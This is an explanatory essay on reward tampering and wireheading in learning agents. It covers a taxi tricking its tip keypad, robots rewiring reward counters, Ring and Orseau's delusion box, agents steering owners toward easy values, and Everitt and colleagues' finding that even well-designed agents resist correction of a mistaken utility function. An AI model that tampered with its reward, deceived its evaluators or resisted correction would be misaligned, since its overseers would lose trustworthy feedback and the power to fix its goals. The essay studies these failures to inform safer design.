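$$r_t = u(o_t)$$

The percept may include the taxi's speed, a camera image, the sound in the cabin and the tip. A simple standard would ignore everything except the tip and subtract the usual tip, say 3, from it. A tip of 4 then gives a reward of 1, and no tip gives a reward of −3.

The designer has told the taxi nothing about violent manoeuvres, so it has to learn about them from experience. If tips average 3 on ten smooth trips and 0.5 on ten trips with hard braking, it can learn that hard braking tends to cost it 2.5 per trip. It would not learn this in a city where passengers tip the same amount however it drives. The performance standard is the same in both cities, but the utility the taxi attaches to different ways of driving changes with the evidence.

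This division of labour is useful because a designer can't list every bad manoeuvre in advance. But what the taxi learns then depends on how well tips reflect good driving, and tips also vary with a passenger's mood and income. If guests at one hotel tip generously, the taxi may learn to wait there and leave other people without a ride. That would be reward gaming, because the taxi exploits a poor standard without interfering with it.

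Russell and Norvig suggest that pain and hunger in animals can also be understood as hard-wired standards. An animal that burns its paw receives information about heat and damage, and its nervous system treats part of that information as bad. The animal can learn which objects burn, but it can't simply decide to enjoy being burned.

Pain also shows how little a fixed standard guarantees. A painkiller reduces the pain signal from a broken ankle without healing the ankle or changing the person's view of pain. Taking one is sometimes sensible, but a person who then walks on the ankle may make the injury worse.

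In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the reward reaches the agent as a separate number, alongside the state. Sutton and Barto suggest giving a can-collecting robot a negative reward when somebody yells at it. But a yell is a sound, so the robot needs a part that recognises yelling and turns it into a negative number. A diagram with a separate arrow for reward leaves this part out. Russell and Norvig's account includes it, because the reward begins as ordinary sensory information that the agent needs a standard to interpret.

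### Why prediction is different

An agent can learn to predict without an external performance standard, as when the taxi learns how its brakes work on a wet road. Russell and Norvig describe the standard here as the universal one that predictions should agree with experiment.

The prediction itself determines what would count as an error. If the taxi expects to slow by 6 metres per second each second and slows by only 4, its squared error is

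$$(6 - 4)^2 = 4$$

and it should lower its prediction for similar roads. To make this correction, it doesn't need to know whether slowing by 4 is good. A getaway driver and an ambulance driver should make the same correction, although they want different things.

Unlike Samuel's program, which compared two of its own estimates, the taxi compares an estimate with a measurement. As long as the taxi can't choose the measurement, it can't remove the error by making all its predictions the same.

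However, the taxi can choose where to drive and therefore which measurements it gets. If its only aim were accurate prediction, it could park in a dark garage and correctly predict darkness all day. Russell and Norvig's design avoids this because prediction errors train only the taxi's model of the world. The external standard still determines which actions are worth taking, and parking all day scores poorly on it because the taxi earns no tips.

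Russell and Norvig summarise learning as changing an agent's components to bring them into "closer agreement with the available feedback information", which improves its performance. When the taxi learns about wet roads, it reaches agreement by correcting its model. With tips, it could also reach agreement by changing the feedback instead of its behaviour.

### Three points of access

The feedback depends on the performance standard, the critic's computation and the information the critic receives. Interfering with any of these can produce the same result.

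Take a taxi whose standard awards one point for each unit of money in tips. The critic adds up the tips that passengers enter on a keypad and sends the total to the learning element. After a rough ride, the passenger enters 0. The taxi could obtain a score of 5 in several ways:

- It could change the standard so that a ride without a tip is worth 5 points.
- It could leave the standard alone and alter the critic's program so that it sends 5 whatever the total is.
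- It could leave both alone and enter a tip of 5 on the keypad itself.

The learning element receives 5 in each case, so it has no way to distinguish them. It will treat both the rough ride and whatever the taxi did to produce the false score as successes. Later researchers formally defined these kinds of reward tampering, and the third case is an example of input tampering.

The textbook requirement rules out only the first method. Russell and Norvig write that one should think of the standard as outside the agent "conceptually", which helps explain the design but doesn't give an engineer a way to enforce the separation. If the standard is a number in memory that the taxi's software can write to, drawing it outside the agent in a diagram will not protect it.

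An engineer could protect the standard and the critic's program fairly directly, for example by running them on a separate computer that accepts no commands from the taxi. The critic's inputs can't be isolated in the same way, because the taxi could learn nothing from tips it had no influence over. A smooth ride leads to a tip, the tip changes what the critic receives, and the taxi learns from the critic's feedback to drive smoothly.

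The designer therefore has to allow some ways of influencing the inputs and prevent others. The taxi should affect the keypad by pleasing passengers, not by sending it signals. Some cases are harder to classify, such as if the taxi keeps the doors locked until the passenger enters a tip, or flatters the passenger just before asking for one. A real passenger still enters the tip, but it may no longer be good evidence about the driving. Eurisko's self-crediting rule was a simpler case because it falsified the inputs directly.

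### Fixed standards and outside standards

"Fixed" and "outside" are different properties. A standard is fixed if it does not change while the agent learns, and outside if something other than the agent holds it. Here "inside" means within the agent's physical body or program, because that is what a designer would usually mean when asking where the standard is.

| | Fixed | Changing |
|---|---|---|
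| Outside the agent | The rules that determine who has won a game of chess | The expectations of a regular taxi passenger |
| Inside the agent | The nervous wiring that makes burns painful to an animal | A target that a program lowers whenever it misses it |

The rules of chess fully satisfy the textbook requirement, but the self-lowering target violates both parts of it. Once the target drops low enough, the program succeeds whatever it does.

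The passenger is outside the taxi, but the taxi can still change her standard. Suppose that she rides every day and compares each ride with the previous one. If $q$ is the quality of today's ride and $e$ is the quality of yesterday's, she tips

$$\text{tip} = \max(0,\ q - e)$$

She starts by expecting a ride of quality 5. A taxi that gives her a ride of quality 8 every day gets a tip of 3 on the first day and nothing afterwards. A taxi that alternates between quality 2 and quality 8 gets nothing on the first and third days and 6 on the second and fourth. After four days, the reliable taxi has earned 3 and the erratic one 12, although the reliable taxi's rides were better on average. The erratic taxi earns more by lowering her expectations and then exceeding them, without touching her, the keypad or its own code.

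One could also call her tipping rule the standard. That rule never changes, and her expectation is just one of its inputs. On this description, the taxi is exploiting a fixed but badly chosen standard. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, and almost any changing standard can be redescribed as a fixed rule that takes more of the past into account. Establishing that a standard is fixed is therefore of little use to a designer who doesn't also ask whether the agent can raise its score without doing the task better.

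A fixed standard inside the agent can work well if the agent can't change or offset it. An animal can't change its response to burns by learning. Samuel's piece-advantage term was less secure because the program's other terms could offset it.

Some changes to a standard are useful. During a heatwave, a taxi company may decide that a cool cabin matters more than saving fuel, and change the standard to match. The 1978 model by Buchanan and colleagues allowed this kind of revision from above. Russell and Norvig's argument really applies only to changes that happen because they make the agent's existing behaviour look better. Keeping the standard fixed and outside the agent is a simple way to prevent those changes, but it prevents useful ones too. The passenger's tips show that keeping the standard outside the agent is not enough by itself.

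### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they place the computation of reward outside the agent because it "defines the task facing the agent" and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily.

The boundary does not depend on what the agent knows, so an agent can know its reward function completely without breaching the requirement that the function be external. It may know exactly how its environment produces rewards and still find them difficult to earn, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

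The boundary between agent and environment can also move, depending on what counts as an action. Sutton and Barto give the example of a person driving a car. The actions could be pedal and steering-wheel movements, the turning forces on the tyres, the driver's muscle twitches or decisions about where to go. The environment includes the car and the driver's own arms if the actions are muscle twitches, and it also includes the skill of steering if they are choices of destination. A complicated robot may contain several agents, and a high-level agent's decisions may form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

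The word "arbitrarily" limits what the rule excludes. A program that can set its own reward to any number at will has no task left to learn. But a robot that can open its casing and rewire its reward circuit doesn't have this control. It has to remove the screws and connect the right wires, and it may fail. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the circuit is still part of the environment, because the robot can influence it but can't change it arbitrarily.

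The mathematics then treats rewiring as it treats any other course of action. Say that the can-collecting robot earns 2 points per step by collecting cans. It could instead spend five steps, without reward, rewiring its counter so that it reports 10 points at every later step. Over 100 steps, ignoring discounting, the two courses of action bring in

$$100 \times 2 = 200 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 95 \times 10 = 950$$

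The better policy in this decision process is to rewire the counter. The process consists only of states, actions, probabilities and rewards, with no separate category for what the designer would call tampering. A robot that learns by trial and error might never discover this policy, but one that did would have no reason within the formal problem to reject it.

Placing the reward outside the agent therefore doesn't protect the reward. Sutton and Barto's rule is a condition on how to set up a learning problem, which would be badly posed if the agent could choose its reward freely. The rule doesn't guarantee that the reward in a physical machine will keep measuring what the designer intended.

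### The internal environment

Sutton and Barto's terminology becomes awkward when the learner is an animal, because the sources of an animal's reward signals are inside its body. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) addresses this by dividing the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the animal. The internal environment consists of systems inside the animal but outside the part that learns and makes decisions. It includes the critic, which sends reward signals to the learner.

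They also distinguish rewards from reward signals. Food is a reward in the psychologist's sense, an object or event that makes an animal come back for more. The brain produces reward signals, partly in response to such objects and events. The same food can produce different signals depending on whether the animal is hungry, so the signal depends on both environments.

This picture also fits the taxi. The tip is an event in the external environment, and the critic that turns it into a number could be in an internal environment. The picture also clarifies the claim that a standard can be inside an animal but outside the learning agent. The hard-wired response to pain is inside the animal's body, but the animal's learning processes can't simply rewrite that response.

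Singh and colleagues mention that animals that lack nothing will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain, and they use this as evidence that animals don't act only to satisfy bodily needs. This behavior also shows that an action in the external environment can affect the reward signal in the internal environment without providing anything the animal needs.

### A search for better rewards

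If an animal's learning processes don't choose its reward function, something else must. Singh and colleagues gave this role to evolution. They define a fitness function, $F$, which scores an agent's whole life, and look for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness on average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

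Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward functions, $E$ is an environment drawn from a range of environments $P$, and $A(r)$ is an agent that learns from reward function $r$. For each reward function, the search runs the agent in many environments. In each one, the agent learns over its lifetime, and the search scores its history, $h$, for fitness. The search then picks the reward function with the highest average score.

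Here fitness serves as the performance measure, and the reward function serves as the performance standard. Singh and colleagues tested whether the best reward function is a copy of the fitness function, using a small simulated world where an agent had to find food in boxes.

The world was a grid of 36 squares. Barriers with gaps in them divided it into four areas. Two of the four corners each held a box. The boxes' positions varied between environments but stayed the same during an agent's life. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing again at each step. Every meal added one to the agent's fitness and satisfied its hunger for one step.

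The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward from each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which assigned rewards according to whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open, half-open or closed. Some were "fitness-based", meaning they gave one reward when the agent had just eaten and another at all other times. In the others, the reward could also depend on the condition of the boxes.

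In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In another, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but there was no food during the first half, so nothing it did then could directly increase its fitness.

The best reward function led to higher fitness than the best fitness-based one, and to much higher fitness than those that gave zero reward for everything except eating. It gave a high reward for having just eaten, but it also gave a higher reward when a box was half open than in other states in which the agent was hungry. In the version with a period without food, the agent therefore spent that period "playing" with the boxes, and it learned where they were and how to reach and open them before the food appeared.

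The two kinds of reward also led to different behavior. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box, waiting for it to close so that they could open it again. Agents with the best reward overall ran back and forth between the two boxes. Running between them usually produced more food, because an open box took ten steps on average to close and the trip to the other box took fewer than ten on average.

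Part of the result follows from the definition. The set of reward functions included the fitness-based ones, so the best function in the whole set could not have lower expected fitness than the best fitness-based one. In the experiment its fitness was higher, because the agent had a limited life and a simple way of learning, and a reward for opening boxes helped it learn something it would need later.

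This is in tension with Sutton and Barto's advice in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that a reward should convey what the designer wants and not how to achieve it. They warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even at the cost of losing the game. Opening a box is likewise only a step towards eating. Singh and colleagues also found reward functions that led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time than the best one did, but these agents got less food because they didn't take the time to eat. So rewarding an intermediate step can help a limited learner, but if the reward is too strong, the agent neglects the purpose of the step. The search could find a good balance because it judged every reward function by fitness.

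In this experiment, what counts as "fixed" also depends on the time scale. The reward function stayed the same during an agent's life, but the search could choose another for the next agent. Fitness stayed the same throughout the search. The agent had no action that could alter its reward function, its critic or the fitness calculation, so the experiment is evidence about choosing a good standard but not about protecting one.

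### Reward computation inside the agent

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg argues the opposite, that the computation of reward belongs inside the agent. Intuitively, a street contains cars, passengers and money, but no reward. A tip is good for a taxi whose aim is to earn money and irrelevant to a police car on the same street. If the same environment can contain agents with different aims, it seems natural to attribute the aims to the agents.

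Russell and Norvig's account of reward partly supports this view. The taxi receives a percept, and a critic inside the taxi works out what the percept means for its performance. But the standard the critic applies still comes from outside, so the agent does the computation without choosing what to compute.

Much of the disagreement with Sutton and Barto depends on what "inside" means. Under their rule, the inside of the agent is whatever it can change at will, so an agent with its reward inside could set that reward to any number. The case for putting reward inside the agent uses the word in a different sense, in which a component can belong to an agent even though the agent's decisions can't alter it. Singh and colleagues' internal environment is such a component, because it belongs to the animal as a whole but not to the part that learns.

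For an agent that learns only from the rewards it has received, moving the boundary changes nothing. Let $f$ be the computation that turns a percept into a reward. The agent's discounted sum is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k f(o_{t+k+1})$$

wherever one draws $f$. If the same percepts arrive in the same order, the learning procedure receives the same numbers and makes the same changes. Moving a line on the diagram will not make the can-collecting robot any more or less likely to rewire its counter.

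Making the reward part of the environment lets researchers give several learning programs the same task and compare their scores. Making it part of the agent lets them reuse one environment for agents with different aims, and it makes the code that computes the reward harder to overlook, since someone building the agent has to write it. These practical advantages don't determine how an agent will behave.

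Behaviour can differ when the agent plans ahead, because it may use a reward function to evaluate outcomes it has never experienced. Two can-collecting robots might, for example, be deciding whether to rewire their counters. The first predicts the numbers its counter will send. It expects 10 points per step after rewiring, so it prefers to rewire. The second has a copy of the present rule, one point per can, and applies it to the future it predicts. If rewiring takes five steps and collects no extra cans, the second robot predicts only the loss of five steps' work, so it keeps collecting.

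The second robot behaves better because it evaluates a possible future by the reward function it has now, while the first uses the reward it will receive in that future. This difference doesn't depend on where the reward is computed. The first robot's counter may be inside its casing, and the second robot could look up the present rule on an external computer. As Sutton and Barto point out, an agent can know how its rewards are computed even when the computation is external.

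## 2007 to 2016: idealised agents that can reach their own reward

A can-collecting robot has a reason to rewire its counter if it chooses actions by predicting what the counter will report, but not if it judges predicted futures by its present rule. Between 2007 and 2016, several researchers examined this difference in idealised agents, which draw the best possible conclusions from what they have perceived and then plan perfectly. Nobody can build such an agent, but it is useful to study because it makes no mistakes, so any failure to do what its designer wanted must come from what the designer told it to maximise.

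### Reward inside the percept

The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives a percept that consists of an observation and a reward:

$$e_t = (o_t, r_t)$$

The reward is a number from 0 to 1. AIXI chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward over a set number of future steps.

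AIXI predicts its percepts by considering every computer program that could be producing them and discarding those that contradict what it has perceived so far. Shorter programs count for more. A program of $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. No real computer could complete this calculation.

AIXI meets the textbook requirement for a fixed standard, because none of its actions can change the rule that more reward is better. But the reward comes from the environment, which AIXI can act on. If AIXI learns that clean floors usually come with high rewards, it values them only for that reason. According to the online forum LessWrong (2020), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could not then use the channel to train it.

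### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put a similar idea into a formal model. They split the environment in two. The inner environment contains the floors, the people and everything else, and it produces percepts in the ordinary way. Each percept then passes through a "delusion box" on its way to the agent. The agent's action also has two parts: an ordinary action in the inner environment, and a program $d_t$ for the box to run. The agent receives

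$$e_t = d_t(e^{\text{inner}}_t)$$

At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. Suppose a cleaning agent neglects a floor and the inner environment sends "dirty, reward 0.2". If the agent has loaded a program into the box that replaces every reward with 1, it receives "dirty, reward 1", so it still sees the dirt. The box stands for any way an agent might interfere with its own percepts, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

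Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward received | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival at a goal that its observations define | Yes, to display the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of percepts it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence it can predict |
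| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No, because the box's output teaches it nothing |

None of them knows about the box in advance. Ring and Orseau assume that each has explored enough to think it likely that a box exists. For the reinforcement-learning agent, they worked out how likely is likely enough. Let $P$ be the probability that there is a box and $\bar r$ the average reward for honest work. They made the comparison as unfavourable to the box as possible: if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and honest work earns the maximum of 1. The agent still prefers the box when

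$$P > P\,\bar r + (1 - P), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work pays 0.6 on average, a probability of about 0.71 is enough.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less convincing to use the box. The value of reaching its goal halves with each step of delay, and only its observations determine whether it has reached the goal. Suppose it would take ten steps to reach the goal without the box, and the box could display the right observations in three. Success is then worth $2^{-3}$ with the box and $2^{-10}$ without it, so the agent uses the box if the probability that it exists is above $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1 per cent.

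The prediction-seeking agent can succeed by making its observations easy to predict, like a taxi that parks in a dark garage and predicts darkness all day. The prediction-seeking and goal-seeking agents both have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world, while the reinforcement-learning agent has to replace only one number, its reward.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains most from percepts that rule out many of the programs it is still considering. It wrote the box's program itself, so it learns nothing new about the inner environment from the output. The agent might try the box once to find out how it works, but it won't leave the box switched on.

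Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but this doesn't follow for most purposes. A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot would have no reason to value clean floors, and might prefer dirt that settles in unpredictable patterns. Their comparison does show that equally intelligent agents can differ in whether they use the delusion box, depending on what they maximise. They presented their results as "statements" with "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could.

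### When the box is worth the trouble

In the model, using the box costs nothing. Suppose instead that an agent needs five unpaid steps to set up the box and then gets a reward of 1 at every step. Honest cleaning pays 0.6 a step. Over $m$ steps, for any $m$ above 5, the two plans bring in

$$0.6\,m \qquad \text{and} \qquad m - 5$$

They are equal at $m = 12.5$. An agent that looks 12 steps ahead expects 7.2 from cleaning and 7 from the box, so it cleans. With the same reward and floors, an agent that looks 13 steps ahead expects 7.8 from cleaning and 8 from the box, so it sets up the box.

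Discounting gives a similar threshold. With discount rate $\gamma$ and no final step, cleaning is worth $0.6/(1-\gamma)$ and the box is worth $\gamma^5/(1-\gamma)$, so the box is worth more when $\gamma^5$ is above 0.6, or $\gamma$ is above about 0.903. At 0.9, the agent still narrowly prefers to clean.

A designer can raise the threshold by increasing the reward for honest work or making the box less reliable. If honest work earns a reward of 0.9 a step, the box is worthwhile only beyond 50 steps. If honest work earns 0.6, a 20 per cent chance that the box fails and leaves the agent with nothing raises the threshold from 12.5 steps to 20. If that chance is 40 per cent or more, the box is never worthwhile. These measures work only while the designer's estimates are accurate, and a more capable agent may find an easier or more reliable way to interfere.

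Now take an agent that values clean floors themselves. Suppose that honest cleaning keeps 60 per cent of the floor clean, which the agent scores as 0.6 a step, and that the floor is entirely dirty if nobody cleans it. Over 100 steps, the two agents evaluate the same plans as follows:

| Plan | Reward maximiser | Agent that values clean floors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean throughout | 60 | 60 |
| Set up the box, then stop cleaning | 95 | 0 |
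| Set up the box, then go back to cleaning | 95 | 57 |

At every horizon, the agent that values clean floors loses by setting up the box, because a false report of 1 adds nothing to its total.

### What an agent does once it has the box

A reward maximiser with a working box can't raise its reward, but it can still lose it. Ring and Orseau explored this in a second model, where the environment contains the agent's code and can rewrite it. They compared the reinforcement-learning agent with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

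They considered a special case in which the only possible replacement for the agent is a "simpleton" that sets the box to return 0. The reinforcement-learning agent then gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so its best behaviour is the same as the survival agent's. It also keeps receiving information from the world, which it needs to avoid threats.

The conclusion depends largely on the special case, in which the agent loses all later reward if its code changes at all. Ring and Orseau thought the conclusion would hold more widely under reasonable conditions. Later work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, discussed below, also allowed for milder outcomes in which a self-deluded agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

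### Rats with electrodes

The usual analogy for the delusion box comes from an experiment by the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), they studied rats that could press a lever to send a pulse of current to their own brains. The rats kept pressing although they got nothing else for it. The researchers inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. The word "wireheading" comes from these experiments.

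The rats are a weak analogy for an idealised agent. They didn't plan to stimulate their brains. People implanted the electrodes and gave the rats a lever that worked at once. A perfect planner would foresee the benefit of a box it had never used and work through five unrewarded steps to get it.

The rats were also poor at maximising stimulation over the long term. In some accounts they neglected to eat, which would eventually leave them unable to press the lever. An idealised agent with a long horizon would eat, repair the lever and keep other rats away from it. Ring and Orseau similarly contrasted their reinforcement-learning agent with human drug users, because the agent doesn't lose its ability to reason.

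Finally, it is unclear whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Some neuroscientists now think it may have caused "wanting" without "liking", as The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* explains. The argument about AIXI requires neither, because it depends only on which plan has the highest expected sum of rewards.

### Judging a change by present goals

One reply to the problem is that an agent should judge any change to itself by the goals it has before the change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003; published again in 2007) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. It can therefore change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

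This protects the utility function, but in Schmidhuber's main example that function is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A cleaning agent of this kind would reject a rewrite that made it value every outcome equally, because it would then stop earning reward, but it would accept one that helped it set every reward input to 1. Ring and Orseau remarked that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box. Schmidhuber mentioned environments where the best course is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever. In such environments, the machine might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher.

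Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued more broadly that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. If an agent that loves books lets someone give it the goal of burning them, it will do badly by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own stored utility function, as when the agent values the time during which the stored function equals zero. Storing the function might take so many resources that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or an agent might deter attackers by adding to its goals a desire to retaliate, even to its own detriment, and revealing that desire to them.

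He also discussed a chess robot that keeps its number of wins in a register. If its utility function is to maximise that number, it can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro proposed defining utility by what one wants to happen in the world. This is the same approach as valuing clean floors instead of reward, but it leaves open how the robot can evaluate that utility in practice, because it has no direct access to the world, only to its percepts and what it infers from them.

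### Valuing the whole history

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed replacing the reward signal with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. This can help because the history includes the actions by which the agent changed its percepts. For example, a cleaning agent may observe "clean" after sweeping the floor or after programming a box to display "clean". A utility function over the whole history can give 1 to the sweeping and 0 to the deception, while a function of only the latest percept has to score them the same.

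However, this form alone guarantees nothing. Total reward is also a function of the history, and Dewey noted that any agent can be described as maximising some utility function of this kind. A designer still has to choose a good function, and cannot score every possible history by hand.

Dewey therefore let the agent learn its values. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what it has observed. It then scores a history $h$ by the average

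$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\; U(h)$$

An agent that can influence the evidence about its utility function may be able to choose the function that is easiest to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some agents have this problem.

Suppose a cleaner thinks it equally likely that its owner wants clean floors or wants to be left alone. It can score 0.6 a step in the first case, and 1 a step in the second by doing nothing. If it asks the owner honestly, its expected score is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.8$ a step. If it can phrase the question so that the owner always answers "leave me alone", and its learning rule accepts that answer, its expected score is 1.

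A better learning rule would give the forced answer no weight. The agent would then be as uncertain as before and could expect only 0.5 from doing nothing, so it would ask honestly. Armstrong instead described an "indifferent" agent that avoids motivated selection altogether. In both cases, the designer has to protect the way the agent learns values as well as the values themselves.

### Valuing a model of the world

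Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining utility over the world even though the agent perceives only part of it. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states the model describes. Hibbard gave his dogs as an example. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness still matters to him.

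If $q$ is the learned model and $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states, the utility of a history $h$ is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

The agent considers each way the world might be, scores it, and weights the score by its probability.

Hibbard tested the idea on paper with a world containing an on/off switch. The switch takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent normally sees the position and scores 1 whenever its latest guess about the next position is right. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box.

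Without the box, the agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

With the box permanently on, the agent loses track of the switch and scores 0.5, so it leaves the box off. If the designer had defined success as a match between the guess and the *observation*, the agent could have displayed its own guess and scored 1 every time.

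In this example, the agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard pointed out that this reason disappears in a deterministic world. Once the agent has an accurate model of such a world, it can predict everything without looking, so it loses nothing by covering its sensors. It would still do worse by using a box that made it miss five steps of cleaning, but it has no reason to refuse one that didn't make it miss any.

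The approach also works only if something in the agent's learned model matches the designer's description. If the utility function refers to the health of a person called John Smith, the agent has to find John Smith and his health in that model, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard conceded that the agent needs an accurate model, but argued that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading, such as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

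Hibbard's case rests on two examples, not a theorem about a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter (2016) later gave a formal condition for a related design in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the "inner state", meaning the state of the world apart from any delusion. An agent whose utility equals the reward it receives does have that incentive.

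### Three ways to value self-modification

Hibbard also proved that an agent that can rewrite itself can keep its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and the environment can't read or alter its program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) extended this result and showed that it depends on how the agent calculates value.

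In their model, every action includes a choice of the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function, but predicts its future actions as though changes to itself had no effect on them. A "realistic" agent uses its present function and also predicts how a change will affect what it does. In a simplified notation,

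$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V(h', \pi)\,] \\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V(h', \pi)\,] \\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V(h', \pi')\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the present step, $u_t$ is the present utility function and $u_{t+1}$ is the next one. $\pi$ is the policy the agent assumes it will follow, and $\pi'$ is the policy it will actually have after the change. Each $V$ continues the same kind of calculation into the future.

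The cleaner that scores 0.6 a step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, can replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. If it did, it would still clean on the present step but would then stop, because it would no longer have a reason to clean.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
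| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that each row of the table holds in general. A hedonistic agent can always reach the maximum possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, by switching to a utility function that assigns the maximum utility to every outcome. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may seriously damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may rewrite its policy, but every policy it adopts will still choose the best actions according to its original utility function.

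The proof for the realistic agent works one step at a time. If a new policy would act badly after some percept the agent might receive, adopting it has a lower value than keeping the old policy, as measured by the agent's current utility function. An agent that chooses optimally therefore won't adopt it. The result covers only situations that the agent's actual choices can lead to, and a new policy may behave badly in others.

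The theorem assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows exactly what each self-modification will do. Its percepts and utilities must not depend directly on the modifications, and nobody else can change its utility function. The model also lets the agent make any modification at any time, but an agent with fewer opportunities would be no more likely to make a harmful modification.

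Everitt and colleagues illustrated the result with a chess agent that is rewarded for winning and finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic one doesn't. They added in a footnote that the theorem doesn't cover an agent that changes the chessboard program so that it reports wins. A realistic agent whose present utility is the reward it receives would make this change, keeping its utility function intact while using the delusion box.

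A designer must therefore ensure that the agent evaluates the future by its present utility function and that this function concerns the world, not the reward signal. Later researchers used causal diagrams to study agents that meet the first condition, which they called "current-reward-function" agents. Schmidhuber's design can meet the first condition and fail the second.

Even an agent that meets both conditions protects bad goals as firmly as good ones. The chess robot in Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers made a mistake in its original utility function. It may also stop itself from learning new values, or stop exploring, if either would lower its expected utility. The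 1978 model of Buchanan and colleagues allowed its fixed standard to be revised from above, but a realistic agent would resist such a revision.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

All these results concern the plan with the highest value, which an agent that learns by trial and error may never find. Everitt and colleagues noted that Q-learning doesn't count as self-modification in their model, because a Q-learning agent follows one fixed rule for turning experience into actions, even though its behaviour changes as it learns.

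Take the box that needs five unpaid steps. Suppose that a learner has four possible actions, picks one at random on 10 per cent of its steps and otherwise does what has worked before. If cleaning has always worked before, then each step of the setup has to come from a random choice. The probability of making the right five in a row is

$$(0.1 \times 0.25)^5 \approx 0.00000001$$

or about one in 100 million for each attempt. The idealised agent sets up the box as soon as it works out the sums, while this learner will probably go on cleaning for as long as anyone runs it.

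That safety comes from how hard the false reward is to reach. If a single action produced it, the learner would soon find that action by chance and repeat it. A rat with a lever is in this situation, so the analogy fits simple learners rather well, though it fits AIXI badly. A learner could also acquire the five steps one at a time if each happened to give a little reward.

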